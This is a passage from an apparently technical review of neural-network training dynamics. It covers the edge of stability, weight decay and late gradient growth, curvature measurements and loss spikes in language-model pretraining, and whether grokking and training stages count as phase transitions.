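They measure S as the curvature along the gradient and report that 606 of 615 instabilities followed such a crossing. This is weaker evidence for their mechanism than the count suggests, because squaring both sides and canceling ‖w‖² gives S > 2/η, which would hold whether the norm had shrunk or the function had become sharper. Their ablations are more informative. Strong weight decay caused spikes in fully connected networks with normalization but not in those without it. Applying weight decay only to the output layer, which is not scale-invariant, caused no pronounced spikes.

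### Rising gradient norms near the end of training

Language models seldom fit their training text completely, so their gradients don't vanish and the equilibrium formula is more relevant to them than the cycle. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, uses it to explain why the gradient norm often rises late in long runs. Rearranging the balance condition gives

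‖∇L(w)‖/‖w‖ = √(2λ/η)

In a ResNet-50 trained with SGD at a constant learning rate, the ratio in every normalized layer converged to this value. Most schedules lower η towards zero, which raises the value, and a hundredfold cut in η raises it tenfold. Near the end of training, the measured ratio lags behind this rising value because the weight norm takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to adjust, which becomes longer as η falls.

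Defazio's correction multiplies the weight decay of normalized layers by η/η_max, where η_max is the highest learning rate in the schedule. This keeps the target ratio at √(2λ/η_max). He tested it on a language model with 120 million weights, trained on 200 billion tokens. With standard AdamW, which applies weight decay directly to the weights rather than through the gradient, the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of training. The correction removed most of this rise, kept the weight norms much steadier and lowered the loss. In a ResNet-50, it removed the rapid rise in gradient norm at the end but left a slow increase over the whole run.

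A falling learning rate may not be the only cause of growth in the gradient norm. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) reports that, in language-model training without a conventional learning-rate schedule, the gradient norm still more than doubled with a weight decay of 0.05 but was steadier with 0.002.

Gradient growth of this kind does not mean a breakdown is near. In the SGD formula, a hundredfold cut in η eventually reduces ‖w‖² tenfold, if G stays the same. The curvature of a given function then rises tenfold, while the threshold 2/η rises a hundredfold.

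### What holds for transformers with AdamW

The scaling laws are only approximate in transformers. Normalization often comes before a linear layer instead of after it, and the layer's output is added to other signals, so its scale can still matter. Defazio treated every linear layer except the output layer as normalized. His derivation for AdamW also ignores momentum and assumes that Adam's divisors barely change from one step to the next. The correction works, which is good evidence that weight decay causes the late rise in gradients, but this doesn't confirm the exact formula.

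Adam also changes how strongly the norm affects stability. Its step hardly depends on the scale of the gradient, so the effective learning rate is proportional to η/‖w‖. Halving the norm therefore doubles the effective learning rate, whereas under SGD it would quadruple. Amin and colleagues point out that growth in the norm likewise lowers the effective learning rate less under Adam than under SGD. They confirmed Adam's scaling in two GPT-2-style models but did not look for periodic breakdowns in those tests. They leave decoupled weight decay, the kind AdamW uses, to future work.

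Li, Zhou and Xu trained a transformer with 187 million weights on 100 billion tokens using AdamW, and loss spikes became more frequent as they raised the weight decay from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1. Turning off weight decay in the feed-forward layers made spikes rarer and lowered the loss. But both nonzero values are at least ten times the 0.05 that Defazio used, and the run used β₂ = 0.999, at which Bai and colleagues had seen Adam's own averages cause spikes in a model of the same size. Repeating the comparison at a lower β₂ would help separate this cause from weight decay. Li, Zhou and Xu do not claim that their critical norm applies to transformers, and Lobacheva and colleagues studied only convolutional networks. None of these experiments has shown the full cycle of shrinking norm, breakdown and recovery in a transformer trained with AdamW.

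## What has been measured in language-model pretraining

Most of the curvature measurements described so far come from small networks trained on a few thousand images. Language-model pretraining could give different results because the network sees most of its text only once, the optimizer is usually AdamW with mini-batches, and the learning rate rises and falls on a schedule. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026), Cai, Huang and colleagues tested over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 pretraining runs of GPT-style transformers with 43, 104, 344 and 787 million weights. In most runs, the learning rate rose over the first 4 per cent of steps, stayed constant, and fell over the last 20 per cent.

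### The edge of convexity

Under Adam, stability depends on the preconditioned Hessian, which can have both positive and negative eigenvalues. Cai and colleagues define a checkpoint as being at the edge of convexity when the smallest eigenvalue is negative but much smaller in magnitude than the largest (at most 10 per cent of it in their experiments).

Even slight negative curvature makes a quadratic model of training diverge. In one set of runs, the smallest eigenvalue was about −850, with a magnitude 9 per cent of the largest eigenvalue's. On a quadratic with that curvature, Adam with fixed divisors, η = 0.004 and β₁ = 0.9 multiplies the weights' distance from the stationary point by about 1.7 at each step, or by more than 100,000 in 22 steps. Lowering the learning rate only slows this growth, yet the real run stays stable. Divergence in a quadratic model therefore does not necessarily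 mean that the learning rate is too high, and a test for the edge of stability has to account for negative curvature first.

The smallest eigenvalue is also harder to measure than the largest. Cai and colleagues ran the Lanczos algorithm on ten mini-batches at the same checkpoint. The top eigenvectors were similar from batch to batch, but the bottom ones were nearly perpendicular to each other. Each batch has its own directions of downward curvature, which largely cancel in the average over the data, so a single batch exaggerates the negative curvature. The researchers therefore draw a new batch at every step and repeat the update

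x ← x − s(A + cI)x

where A is the batch's preconditioned Hessian (plus a negligible term for weight decay), s is a small step and c is a trial value. If c is too small to cancel the negative curvature, x grows. By repeatedly halving the range of possible values, they find the smallest c at which x stays bounded, and −c is their estimate of the smallest eigenvalue.

### Simulating the critical learning rate

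With that estimate, Cai and colleagues look for the critical learning rate, the largest rate at which the local quadratic model stays bounded:

1. Take a checkpoint with its momentum, and freeze Adam's divisors at their current values.
2. Replace each batch's loss with its second-order approximation around the checkpoint.
3. Add c to every eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian, to cancel the negative curvature.
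4. Run AdamW on this model for 25 or 50 steps at several learning rates, typically from 0.6 to 1.4 times the one used in training, with the same sequence of batches each time.
5. Find the lowest rate at which the distance from the checkpoint reaches 100,000.

The checkpoint counts as at the edge of stability if this rate is within 10 per cent of the training rate. For full-batch gradient descent, this definition gives the familiar 2/η threshold. For mini-batches, it requires mean-square stability in the directions of positive curvature, so it also accounts for variation between batches.

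At one checkpoint, the simulation showed no clear boundary between stable and unstable learning rates without step 3. The boundary appeared when c was set to its estimated value, about 408, and was still visible at 600, so the method does not need a precise estimate of c. The correction introduces a bias because it raises the largest eigenvalue along with the smallest. If c is 9 per cent of the largest eigenvalue and the batches are identical, the calculated critical rate is about 8 per cent too low, an error that takes up most of the 10 per cent margin.

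Freezing the divisors is a stronger assumption, because at the β₂ of 0.95 used here, Adam's average of squared gradients covers about 20 steps, and the simulation runs for longer than that. In real training, a growing oscillation would enlarge the divisors and help restore stability. An explosion in the simulation is therefore evidence that the run is near its threshold, but it does not mean the run would diverge.

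Rare tokens also complicated the measurements. A token that the model seldom sees has a tiny v, so its row of weights can dominate the preconditioned curvature when the token appears. Cai and colleagues used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens instead of GPT-2's 50,257 and removed about 6 per cent of the test sequences, which contained rare tokens or bursts of uncommon ones. These changes made the measurements cleaner but excluded a possible source of instability in ordinary runs with large vocabularies.

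### How often training is at the edge

For the three larger models, Cai and colleagues tried eight peak learning rates, from about 0.0003 to 0.04, and tested ten checkpoints from the constant phase of each run. At the three lowest peaks, 54 of the 90 checkpoints were at the edge of stability and 79 were at the edge of convexity. Many of the others only just missed the 10 per cent margin. In the 104-million-weight model, at peaks up to 0.01, the critical rate was between 0.9 and 1.2 times the training rate at 51 of 60 checkpoints. These checkpoints were therefore often close to the edge, but not always at it.

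Higher learning rates pushed training past the edge of stability. At peak rates of 0.01 and above, only 12 of 90 checkpoints were at the edge, and at 38 of the 90, the simulations diverged at every learning rate. At a peak of 0.04, the critical rate was on average about a tenth of the training rate. Training continued past the edge but ended with a higher loss.

Cai and colleagues link this regime to learning rates well above the best ones, but their largest model went past the edge even at its best peak rate, 0.0025. Across its runs with peaks of 0.0025 and above, the critical rate was more than 10 per cent below the training rate at 44 of 50 checkpoints. Only ten of the 50 came from the 0.0025 run, so at least four of those ten were past the edge by this measure.

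### The batch-size threshold

Whether the model trained near the edge of stability also depended on the batch size. With batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences, the 43-million-weight model stayed near the edge for most of training. With batches of 256, it was near the edge only at the first checkpoints, and from step 3,600 on, none of the simulated rates exploded. The researchers lowered the learning rate along with the batch size, to about 0.0014 for the smallest batches. The lower learning rate alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the same model was at the edge in another experiment with a peak learning rate of 0.0005.

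When the comparison was repeated on five text datasets, the batch size at which the edge appeared had a correlation of 0.95 with the critical batch size, defined here as the largest batch size that kept the final loss within 0.3 per cent of the best. Neither batch size was consistently larger than the other, and five datasets are too few to establish a law.

The result for small batches is hard to reconcile with the restarts by Meterez and colleagues, which pointed to instability from batch variation in language models trained with small and medium batches. The test used by Cai and colleagues may partly explain the conflict. It runs one sequence of batches for at most 50 steps, but mean-square instability can come from rare streaks of unusually sharp batches, which a single short simulation will usually miss. This problem is worst for small batches because they vary most. Meterez and colleagues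 used several orderings and a wider range of learning rates. Running the test at batch size 256 with many orderings would show whether the edge disappears there.

### After the learning rate falls

In small networks trained with full batches, sharpness rose after a learning-rate cut until it reached the new threshold or training ended. In the language models, sharpness often did not reach the new threshold. Cai and colleagues abruptly cut the learning rate of the 43-million-weight model in six runs. All six had been at the edge of stability in most checkpoints before the cut.

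| Peak rate | Fraction kept after the cut | Later checkpoints at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.6 | none |
| 0.002 | 0.45 | none |
| 0.002 | 0.3 | none |
| 0.008 | 0.7 | 26 of 36 |
| 0.004 | 0.7 | 7 of 36 |
| 0.0005 | 0.7 | none |

The first run cut the learning rate to 0.6 of its previous value. If the curvature had stayed the same, the critical rate would have been 1.67 times the new rate. The median ratio afterwards was 1.3, so the curvature was still responding and had risen part of the way back to the threshold. After a cut to 0.3 of the previous value, none of the simulated learning rates caused an explosion at 35 of 41 later checkpoints.

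A low learning rate also slows progressive sharpening, because the weights move less at each step. This may be why the run with a peak learning rate of 0.008 returned to the edge of stability and the one with a peak of 0.0005 did not, though it might have with more training. Gradually decaying the learning rate had similar effects and also weakened the negative curvature. Once the learning rate was below half its peak, the smallest eigenvalue had risen from about −850 to between −540 and −56.

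### The objection to batch sharpness

Batch sharpness is the alternative definition of the edge of stability for mini-batch training. Cai and colleagues object that it does not reduce to the original definition when the batch is the whole dataset, and that most of the evidence for it comes from small image classifiers trained with plain SGD.

With full batches, batch sharpness becomes the curvature along the gradient, which equals the sharpness only if the gradient points along the top eigenvector of the Hessian. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 with full batches. The sharpness rose gradually, while the curvature along the gradient stayed nearly constant and then jumped to 2/η. Measuring batch sharpness would therefore have missed most of the progressive sharpening, but would still have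 detected when the run reached the edge of stability.

Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues have extended the measurements to SGD with momentum, which slightly weakens the second point. But they too used small image classifiers, so whether batch sharpness describes AdamW in a language model remains untested.

### Critical sharpness in a 7-billion-weight model

The simulation needs many Hessian-vector products. Critical sharpness, a measure from Kalra and colleagues, takes less computation. It is 2 divided by the smallest step size at which the next update would raise the loss. To find that step size, they double or halve a first guess until one step size lowers the loss and another, twice as large, raises it. They then repeatedly halve the interval between the two.

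They call this step size the critical learning rate too, but it concerns the loss after one step, while the simulation by Cai and colleagues tests whether many steps stay bounded. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the square of the gradient's component along its eigenvector.

Kalra and colleagues first compared critical sharpness with the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian in a transformer with about 100 million weights, trained with AdamW on about a million tokens per step. The eigenvalue fell as the learning rate warmed up, stayed at the stability threshold while the rate was constant, and rose again as the rate decayed. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern, but was somewhat below the threshold while the rate was constant.

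They then measured critical sharpness in published checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Its developers had first trained it on 4 trillion tokens while gradually lowering the learning rate. In a second stage, called mid-training, they trained it on 50 billion tokens of more selected text while lowering the rate to zero. Critical sharpness dropped quickly at the start, then rose through the rest of both stages. This is direct evidence of progressive sharpening in a model far larger than those in earlier experiments.

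Kalra and colleagues did not show that OLMo 2 was at the edge of stability. They used batches about 60 times smaller than the original ones and had to rebuild Adam's running averages over 100 steps, so the curvature values they measured cannot be compared with the original run's threshold. The learning rate was also falling almost throughout, and the experiments with abrupt cuts showed that curvature can rise after the rate falls without reaching the threshold.

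A run at a constant learning rate would be easier to interpret. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open language models, five of which trained on 15 to 22 trillion tokens and kept a constant rate to the end of pretraining. Its developers released checkpoints and logs from every stage of training, so researchers could test whether such models stay at the edge of stability.

Kalra and colleagues also used the method to choose data for mid-training. They took an update computed on a mixture of mathematics and ordinary pretraining text, and measured how far the weights could move along it before the loss on the pretraining text rose. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction was about ten times that of the other tasks. At about 70 per cent pretraining text, the weights could move roughly the same distance before the loss rose on each task.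 When they trained on a billion tokens, about 60 per cent pretraining text gave the best compromise between learning mathematics and keeping general knowledge. Curvature was useful here for predicting forgetting, which is a separate problem from predicting instability.

### Controlling curvature during training

*Taming Curvature* tracked the largest eigenvalue at every step in transformers with up to 3 billion weights, starting each power iteration from the previous step's eigenvector. At a peak learning rate of 0.008, an 8-layer model trained smoothly. Models with 16 and 32 layers had surges in preconditioned curvature during learning-rate warmup, along with loss spikes and divergence. The surges and spikes coincided, so it is unclear which came first. As in the Slingshot effect, a large update made for another reason could move the weights into a sharply curved region.

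The researchers then tried to prevent the surges with a method called architecture warm-up. Half of the layers start with their weights frozen at zero, so they pass their input through unchanged. After the learning rate finishes rising, these layers start training in four groups, 500 steps apart. The full network is in use only once the learning rate has started to fall and the stability threshold has started to rise.

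On the web-text dataset FineWeb, a model with a billion weights and a peak learning rate of 0.008 reached a perplexity of 25.0 with architecture warm-up. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. With QK-Norm, which normalizes the query and key vectors inside attention, the model reached 49.9, and with no stabilizer it diverged. That learning rate is 20 times the peak of 0.0004 in the same paper's well-tuned standard recipe. At the lower rate, architecture warm-up only matched the usual learning-rate warm-up, though training was steadier. The comparison shows that the method tolerates high learning rates, but not that it trains better models at normal ones. Freezing layers also changes more than the curvature, so the result supports the curvature explanation but doesn't establish that curvature alone is responsible.

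### Spikes in developers' own reports

According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), it is an open problem whether loss spikes in large pretraining runs are catapults, crossings of the stability threshold, or escapes from one low-loss region to another. None of the developers' reports below includes curvature measurements, so the causes they propose are inferred from which remedies worked.

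The fullest account is the retrospective on a 32-billion-parameter model from Marin, an open language-model project. Unlike an earlier 8-billion-parameter run with much the same recipe, this run had many loss spikes, from which it recovered quickly. Around step 56,400, the team lowered the cap on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2. Around step 72,200, it also began to limit updates whose size was more than two standard deviations above the recent average, and it tried skipping them. These measures reduced the spikes but did not stop them. Near step 80,000, after 2.7 trillion tokens, the loss spiked and did not return to its previous level.

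The Marin team first kept the architecture and rebuilt the optimizer's state, which steadied the gradients for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. Switching the optimizer from AdamW to Muon only delayed the spikes. The team then took the weights from step 80,000, added QK-Norm, and warmed the learning rate up again. The loss jumped but recovered within about 10 billion tokens (6.5 billion according to Marin's training log), and the spikes disappeared.

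Marin concludes that the instability came from attention. The other remedies failed, and training stayed stable for a long stretch after QK-Norm was added, which supports this conclusion. But QK-Norm could have worked by limiting the attention scores, lowering the curvature, or both.

Marin's retrospective reports that large updates came before the jumps in gradient norm, which came before the loss spikes. With Adam, an update can grow before the gradient does if the divisors have shrunk or if successive gradients have started to point the same way. Logging the divisors separately from the momentum would distinguish these cases.

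OLMo 2 also uses QK-Norm, and its developers reported fewer spikes after changing the model's normalization. As Raschka points out in *QK-Norm*, they moved other normalization layers at the same time, so it is hard to say how much QK-Norm contributed.

Another remedy, QK-Clip, came with the language model Kimi K2 in 2025 and addresses the growth of attention scores under Muon. After an update, if the largest score in an attention head exceeds a limit, QK-Clip scales down that head's query and key weights. Kimi K2's limit was 100, according to *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026). *Motif 3* (2026), which describes another model, reports that when several heads shared the same keys in preliminary experiments, one version of the rule shrank the shared key weights faster than training could restore them, until they approached zero.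 In the high-learning-rate tests of *Taming Curvature*, runs with QK-Clip diverged on all three datasets.

Some loss spikes need no intervention. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes spikes in a model trained on a mixture of text, biological sequences and molecular structures. The loss recovered on its own within a few steps, and validation loss was about the same before and after each prominent spike. The developers attribute the spikes to occasional batches with large gradients, which is plausible for such mixed data, but they did not test this explanation.

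### Late divergence in the output layer

The loss of Marin's earlier model with 8 billion weights began to rise late in training, when the learning rate was already low. The weights of the output layer, which produces the logits, were growing very large. According to the team's log, *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, adding z-loss stopped both. Z-loss is a small penalty on the squared logarithm of the softmax's denominator, which discourages extreme logits. The stability threshold is highest when the learning rate is lowest, so an ordinary crossing is an unlikely explanation, though nobody can rule it out without curvature measurements.

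Rounding error may also cause late instability. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) studied language models whose loss looks healthy for most of a run, then rises and never recovers. They trained models with 404 million weights on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the amount usually considered compute-optimal. Two runs with different learning rates had nearly the same loss for most of training. Then, in the run with the higher rate, the loss began to climb and the logits grew faster and faster.

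The growth starts with Adam, which scales each token's gradients by amounts that depend on how common the token is. The output layer's gradients sum to zero across the vocabulary, but the scaled updates do not, so the mean output vector drifts. As in the Slingshot effect, this drift does not by itself change any prediction. But many language models train with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Once the logits are that large, rounding can erase differences that would change the predictions.

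Chen and colleagues varied the precision of the output layer in models with 28 million weights. The version entirely in 16 bits diverged first, a mixed-precision version diverged later, and a 32-bit version stayed stable. The logits grew in all three, so growth alone was not enough to cause the divergence. Liu and colleagues had also seen logits grow in a language model with a 64-bit loss.

Training only the output layer with SGD and momentum prevented both the growth and the divergence. The problem was more likely in these models because they trained at high learning rates and the 404-million-weight models lacked the weight decay that delays it. Chen and colleagues did not measure curvature, but changing the precision tests the cause more directly than showing that a remedy works.

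Marin's 32-billion-weight model used z-loss and Defazio's weight-decay correction in its final phase and showed no such divergence, but it did have one more late jump. Near step 190,000, in a first attempt at the final phase, the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, while the validation loss was unaffected. The Marin team suspected its shuffling method, which could put related documents in the same stretch of training. It restarted from step 160,000 with a better shuffle and cleaner mathematics data, and the jump did not recur. The jump had come from a change in the training text rather than from instability in the optimizer.

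## Which of these changes are phase transitions

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the state of a large system, such as water freezing, while a quantity such as temperature varies smoothly. Papers on neural networks apply the term to several kinds of event. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) uses it both for reaching the edge of stability and for a sudden gain in what a model can do. Separate names are useful because each kind of event needs different evidence.

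| Name used here | What changes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Regime change | The optimizer becomes stable or unstable | A stability measure crosses its threshold, and changing the step size can reverse the change |
| Functional change | The network computes something different | Behavior on held-out data changes, or a new internal mechanism appears, and the change lasts |
| Statistical transition | The preferred region of weight space, or the usual outcome of training, switches as the data vary | The switch happens at a predictable amount of data and sharpens as the system grows |

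One episode can belong to more than one row. Grokking, for example, is a functional change by definition, and researchers disagree about whether it is also a statistical transition.

### Learning rate, precision and held-out data

Reaching the edge of stability is a regime change, because cutting the learning rate makes a network stable again without changing its weights. The stability threshold doesn't require a large system, since even a parabola with a single weight has one.

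The timing of a functional change can also depend on the learning rate. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats grokking, in a simplified linear model, as an escape from a poor solution driven by mini-batch noise. The logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. If this held exactly, halving the learning rate would square the waiting time, turning 1,000 steps into a million. So a change whose timing shifts with the learning rate is not necessarily a regime change. A better test is to lower the learning rate after the event. Oscillation at the edge of stability should die down, while a network that has grokked should keep its accuracy on held-out data.

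Slingshot spikes disappear with the 64-bit loss of Liu and colleagues or the corrected 32-bit loss in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026), which suggests that numerical error triggers them. The spikes can still affect what a network learns, and they can come with better or worse generalization depending on how the weight norm is controlled. Without weight decay, they can come with jumps in test accuracy, but *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* reports that with weight decay they only slowed and impaired grokking.

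Precision can also affect learning when there is no spike. Prieto and colleagues found that test performance improved further with a 64-bit softmax. If a change vanishes at higher precision, rounding helped cause it, but the network's function may still have changed.

In *A Hessian View of Grokking in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues separated instability from grokking by smoothing the training loss. They trained a GPT-2-style transformer on arithmetic tasks with strong weight decay, which it needed to grok, and the training loss oscillated strongly. When they added Gaussian noise to the weights, the loss became smoother and the network still grokked, so strong oscillation is not necessary for grokking. On seven tasks, it grokked at least 50 per cent faster than with existing methods. This does not show that oscillation had been slowing the network down, because the noise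 also favors flatter regions, which could have caused the speedup.

### Whether the change sharpens with size

In a finite system, even a true phase transition is slightly rounded, so a steep curve from one network is not enough to distinguish a transition from a rapid but smooth change. Physicists tell them apart by comparing systems of different sizes. At a transition, the change becomes steeper as the system grows, and fluctuations at the transition point also grow.

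In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to addition modulo a prime p. They used p as the system size and varied the fraction of the p² possible sums that the network trained on, keeping the same two-layer transformer throughout. On held-out sums, they measured the logarithm of the ratio between the variance in the top five directions of the network's internal activations and the variance in all the other directions. Their main experiment covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions, with 50 random seeds for each combination.

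The change from spread-out to concentrated activations became steeper as p grew. A Binder-like ratio, calculated for each prime, compares the average fourth power of the measure with its average square across seeds. At a phase transition, the curves of this ratio for different primes should cross near the same point, and they crossed at a training fraction of about 0.39. In a denser set of runs, with six primes up to 397, the crossing was at 0.42 and its spread fell from 0.057 to 0.019.

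As size increases, the variance between seeds should keep growing at a transition but level off in a smooth change. On the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing fitted models, continued growth did better than leveling off by 11.4 points in the main experiment and 16.8 in the denser one. This is strong evidence against the leveling-off curve tested, though other smooth curves might fit better. The primes also span less than a factor of eight, a short range for predicting the behavior of very large systems.

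This result concerns the amount of data, not training time. Bi and colleagues averaged their measure over the last 40 recorded checkpoints, so they showed that the outcome of training switches at a certain training fraction. They did not test whether the sudden rise in test accuracy during a single run sharpens with p.

They also could not determine whether the transition is first-order or continuous. In a first-order transition, such as freezing, two distinct states can coexist at the transition point, whereas in a continuous one the system passes from one state to the other without a jump. At the two largest primes the Binder-like ratio became negative, which suggests a first-order transition, but the values from different seeds formed one cluster instead of the two expected from coexisting states.

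Theoretical work also leaves open what kind of transition grokking is. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) derives an analogy between grokking and a first-order transition. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) solves two models of grokking exactly and obtains critical exponents, the powers that describe how quantities scale near a transition. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) estimates such exponents from trained networks. These papers study different models and tasks, so grokking may not be the same kind of transition in all of them.

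### Switches in the Bayesian posterior

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, gives the term a precise meaning that does not involve training steps. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, given n examples. It prefers the region of weight space with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

nL + λ log n

where L is the lowest loss in the region and λ is its learning coefficient. The learning coefficient measures how fast the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the allowed loss falls, so a low value means that many nearby settings do almost equally well. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 multiplies n by 10 but log n by only 1.5. With more data, the learner can therefore switch from a region with a low λ to one with a lower loss and a higher λ.

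*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. The network's weights can be drawn as six points in a plane, and in many good solutions the outer points form a regular polygon. The pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and a learning coefficient of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and a coefficient of 8.5. The theory predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. When the researchers sampled weights from the Bayesian posterior, using ten datasets of each size, the switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples.

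They then trained the same network with SGD. The loss had plateaus near the same polygons, separated by sudden drops, but the switch from pentagon to hexagon never appeared. A Bayesian learner can shift its probability between distant regions of parameter space, but SGD has to pass through the parameters in between, where a barrier may block it. Chen and colleagues conclude that neither kind of transition necessarily implies the other. They conjecture a weaker link, that each transition seen in training has a Bayesian counterpart. Most of the SGD transitions they observed were consistent with this, and two were inconclusive.

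The number of training steps therefore cannot substitute for n. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, distinguish the two when they study grokking, in which the dataset is fixed and only the weights change. They trained two-layer networks with squared activations and 1,024 hidden units on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. After the network had fitted its training data, the estimated learning coefficient peaked and then fell as validation accuracy rose sharply. The estimate detected this functional change using only training data.

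Cullen and colleagues interpret the decline as a move from a memorizing region to a generalizing one with a lower learning coefficient. Their formulas do not predict this decline directly. For this network, they give a coefficient of 80,896 for a typical generalizing solution and at most 27,136 for memorization. These numbers are not comparable because the memorization formula holds the first layer's weights fixed. A trained solution that uses fewer distinct units would also have a lower coefficient than the typical one. The evidence for the decline is therefore experimental. To show a statistical transition as well, the researchers would have to vary the dataset size and find where the preferred region switches.

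### Stages found by measurement

Other researchers look for stages without deciding in advance which ability or mechanism to track. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the learning coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They placed a boundary wherever the curve briefly leveled off, which gave five stages:

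| Steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | to predict the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | to use token positions and common short phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | to continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text |
| after 17,000 | no significant change found |

The researchers measured these abilities separately from the learning coefficient, so the match is good evidence that most of the stages involve functional changes. Similar stages appeared with other random seeds. A small transformer trained on linear regression also had five stages, and again they found no significant change in the last one.

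Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that training is always in one of a few hidden states and infers them from measurements. The measurements were 14 statistics of the weights, such as norms and singular values, recorded in 40 runs of each task. On addition modulo 113, the path through the states was related to how soon a network generalized. Two runs went directly from the initial state to the final one and averaged 1,810 epochs. The 34 runs that passed through one particular state on the way averaged 2,950 epochs, and the four that started with a different detour averaged 5,450.

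The time spent in each state accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in when runs generalized. A strong relationship is expected, because a run that stays longer in an early state will generalize later. The detours depended on how the network was trained. Adding layer normalization and reducing the batch size made the network learn about 30 times faster, and every run then took the same path. Removing batch normalization and shortcut connections from an image classifier split its single path into a fast and a slow one.

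A hidden Markov model will divide even a smooth training run into discrete states, so finding such states is not evidence that training itself is discrete. Hu and colleagues describe the training of the original image classifier as smooth, with weight norms that rise throughout, but their method still found five states in it.

In much larger models, Li, Agrawal and colleagues found three stages of training while the loss fell almost steadily (*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, NeurIPS 2025). They ran 15,000 text sequences through each checkpoint of OLMo 2 and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, and calculated the effective rank of the final activations, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary. The rank fell quickly at first, then grew two- to threefold, and then shrank again.

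During the expansion, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training text. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, came during the later contraction. Li and colleagues describe these links as mainly correlational. The initial fall coincided with learning-rate warmup, so the schedule may have caused it. Training the same model with a longer warmup would help test this. The 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model seemed to expand and contract again late in training, so the number of stages is not fixed.

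### The case for gradual change

These stages may be less distinct than they look. A skill that needs two components improves slowly until both are partly in place, then quickly, then slowly again as little remains to be learned. The two-weight network with output uv and target 1 already behaves this way. If both weights start equal and small, the output s follows

ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

under gradient flow, where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. This is an S-shaped curve. Starting from s = 0.0001, the output takes 4.6 units of time to reach one half, but only 2.2 units to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of the target. Starting from 10⁻⁸ doubles the wait to 9.2 and leaves the climb at 2.2. The climb looks more sudden after a longer wait, yet nothing crosses a threshold and no second solution takes over.

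The choice of time axis can exaggerate how abrupt a change looks. On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 100,000, a change that lasts from step 50,000 to the end takes up 6 per cent of the width but half of the training. Hoogland and colleagues located their stage boundaries in logarithmic time. Their fourth stage lasted 8,500 steps, as many as all the earlier stages together, whereas a Slingshot can ruin a network's predictions in a single step. Hoogland and colleagues also found that the attention heads involved in continuing patterns had begun to work together in the second stage, before this had any measurable effect on the model's outputs.

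Accuracy can also make a gradual change look abrupt, because an answer counts as correct once its logit is the largest. In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026), accuracy on a small logical task jumped at epoch 27 in a typical run, while a measure based on bursts of gradient activity changed continuously. Nanda and colleagues had already found that a network gradually built its method for modular addition long before its test loss fell.

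Averaging has the opposite effect, since many small S-shaped gains at different times add up to a smooth curve. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore argue, against the gradual view, that a smooth loss can hide many sudden improvements. They trained a transformer with 9 million weights to add three-digit numbers and split the change in each output token's loss among 50 directions in weight space, taken from top Hessian eigenvectors at different times. They then grouped tokens whose losses changed in similar ways along the same direction.

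Grouping by the ordinary loss largely separated the digit positions but not the cases that required carrying a 1. When the researchers split the loss by direction, one group was 97 per cent carries. They also found a "hidden breakthrough" after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened, in 35.5 per cent of the groups from the split loss and in none from the ordinary loss. In a language model with 40 million weights, the same method found groups such as commas after a parenthetical phrase.

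The groups are good evidence that a flat loss curve can hide the learning of specific skills, but weaker evidence that the learning is sudden. A breakthrough is defined as the point where a curve bends most sharply, and every curve has such a point, even one that bends gently. Measuring how long each improvement takes would be a more direct test.

Hoogland and colleagues' best reply to the gradual view is that their stage boundaries match changes in behavior they measured separately, so the stages are useful even without sharp edges. They also expect the changes to be more gradual in larger models, whereas a statistical transition should sharpen as the system grows. If they are right, their stages are functional changes and not transitions in the physicist's sense.

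## What curvature diagnostics can and cannot show in each phase

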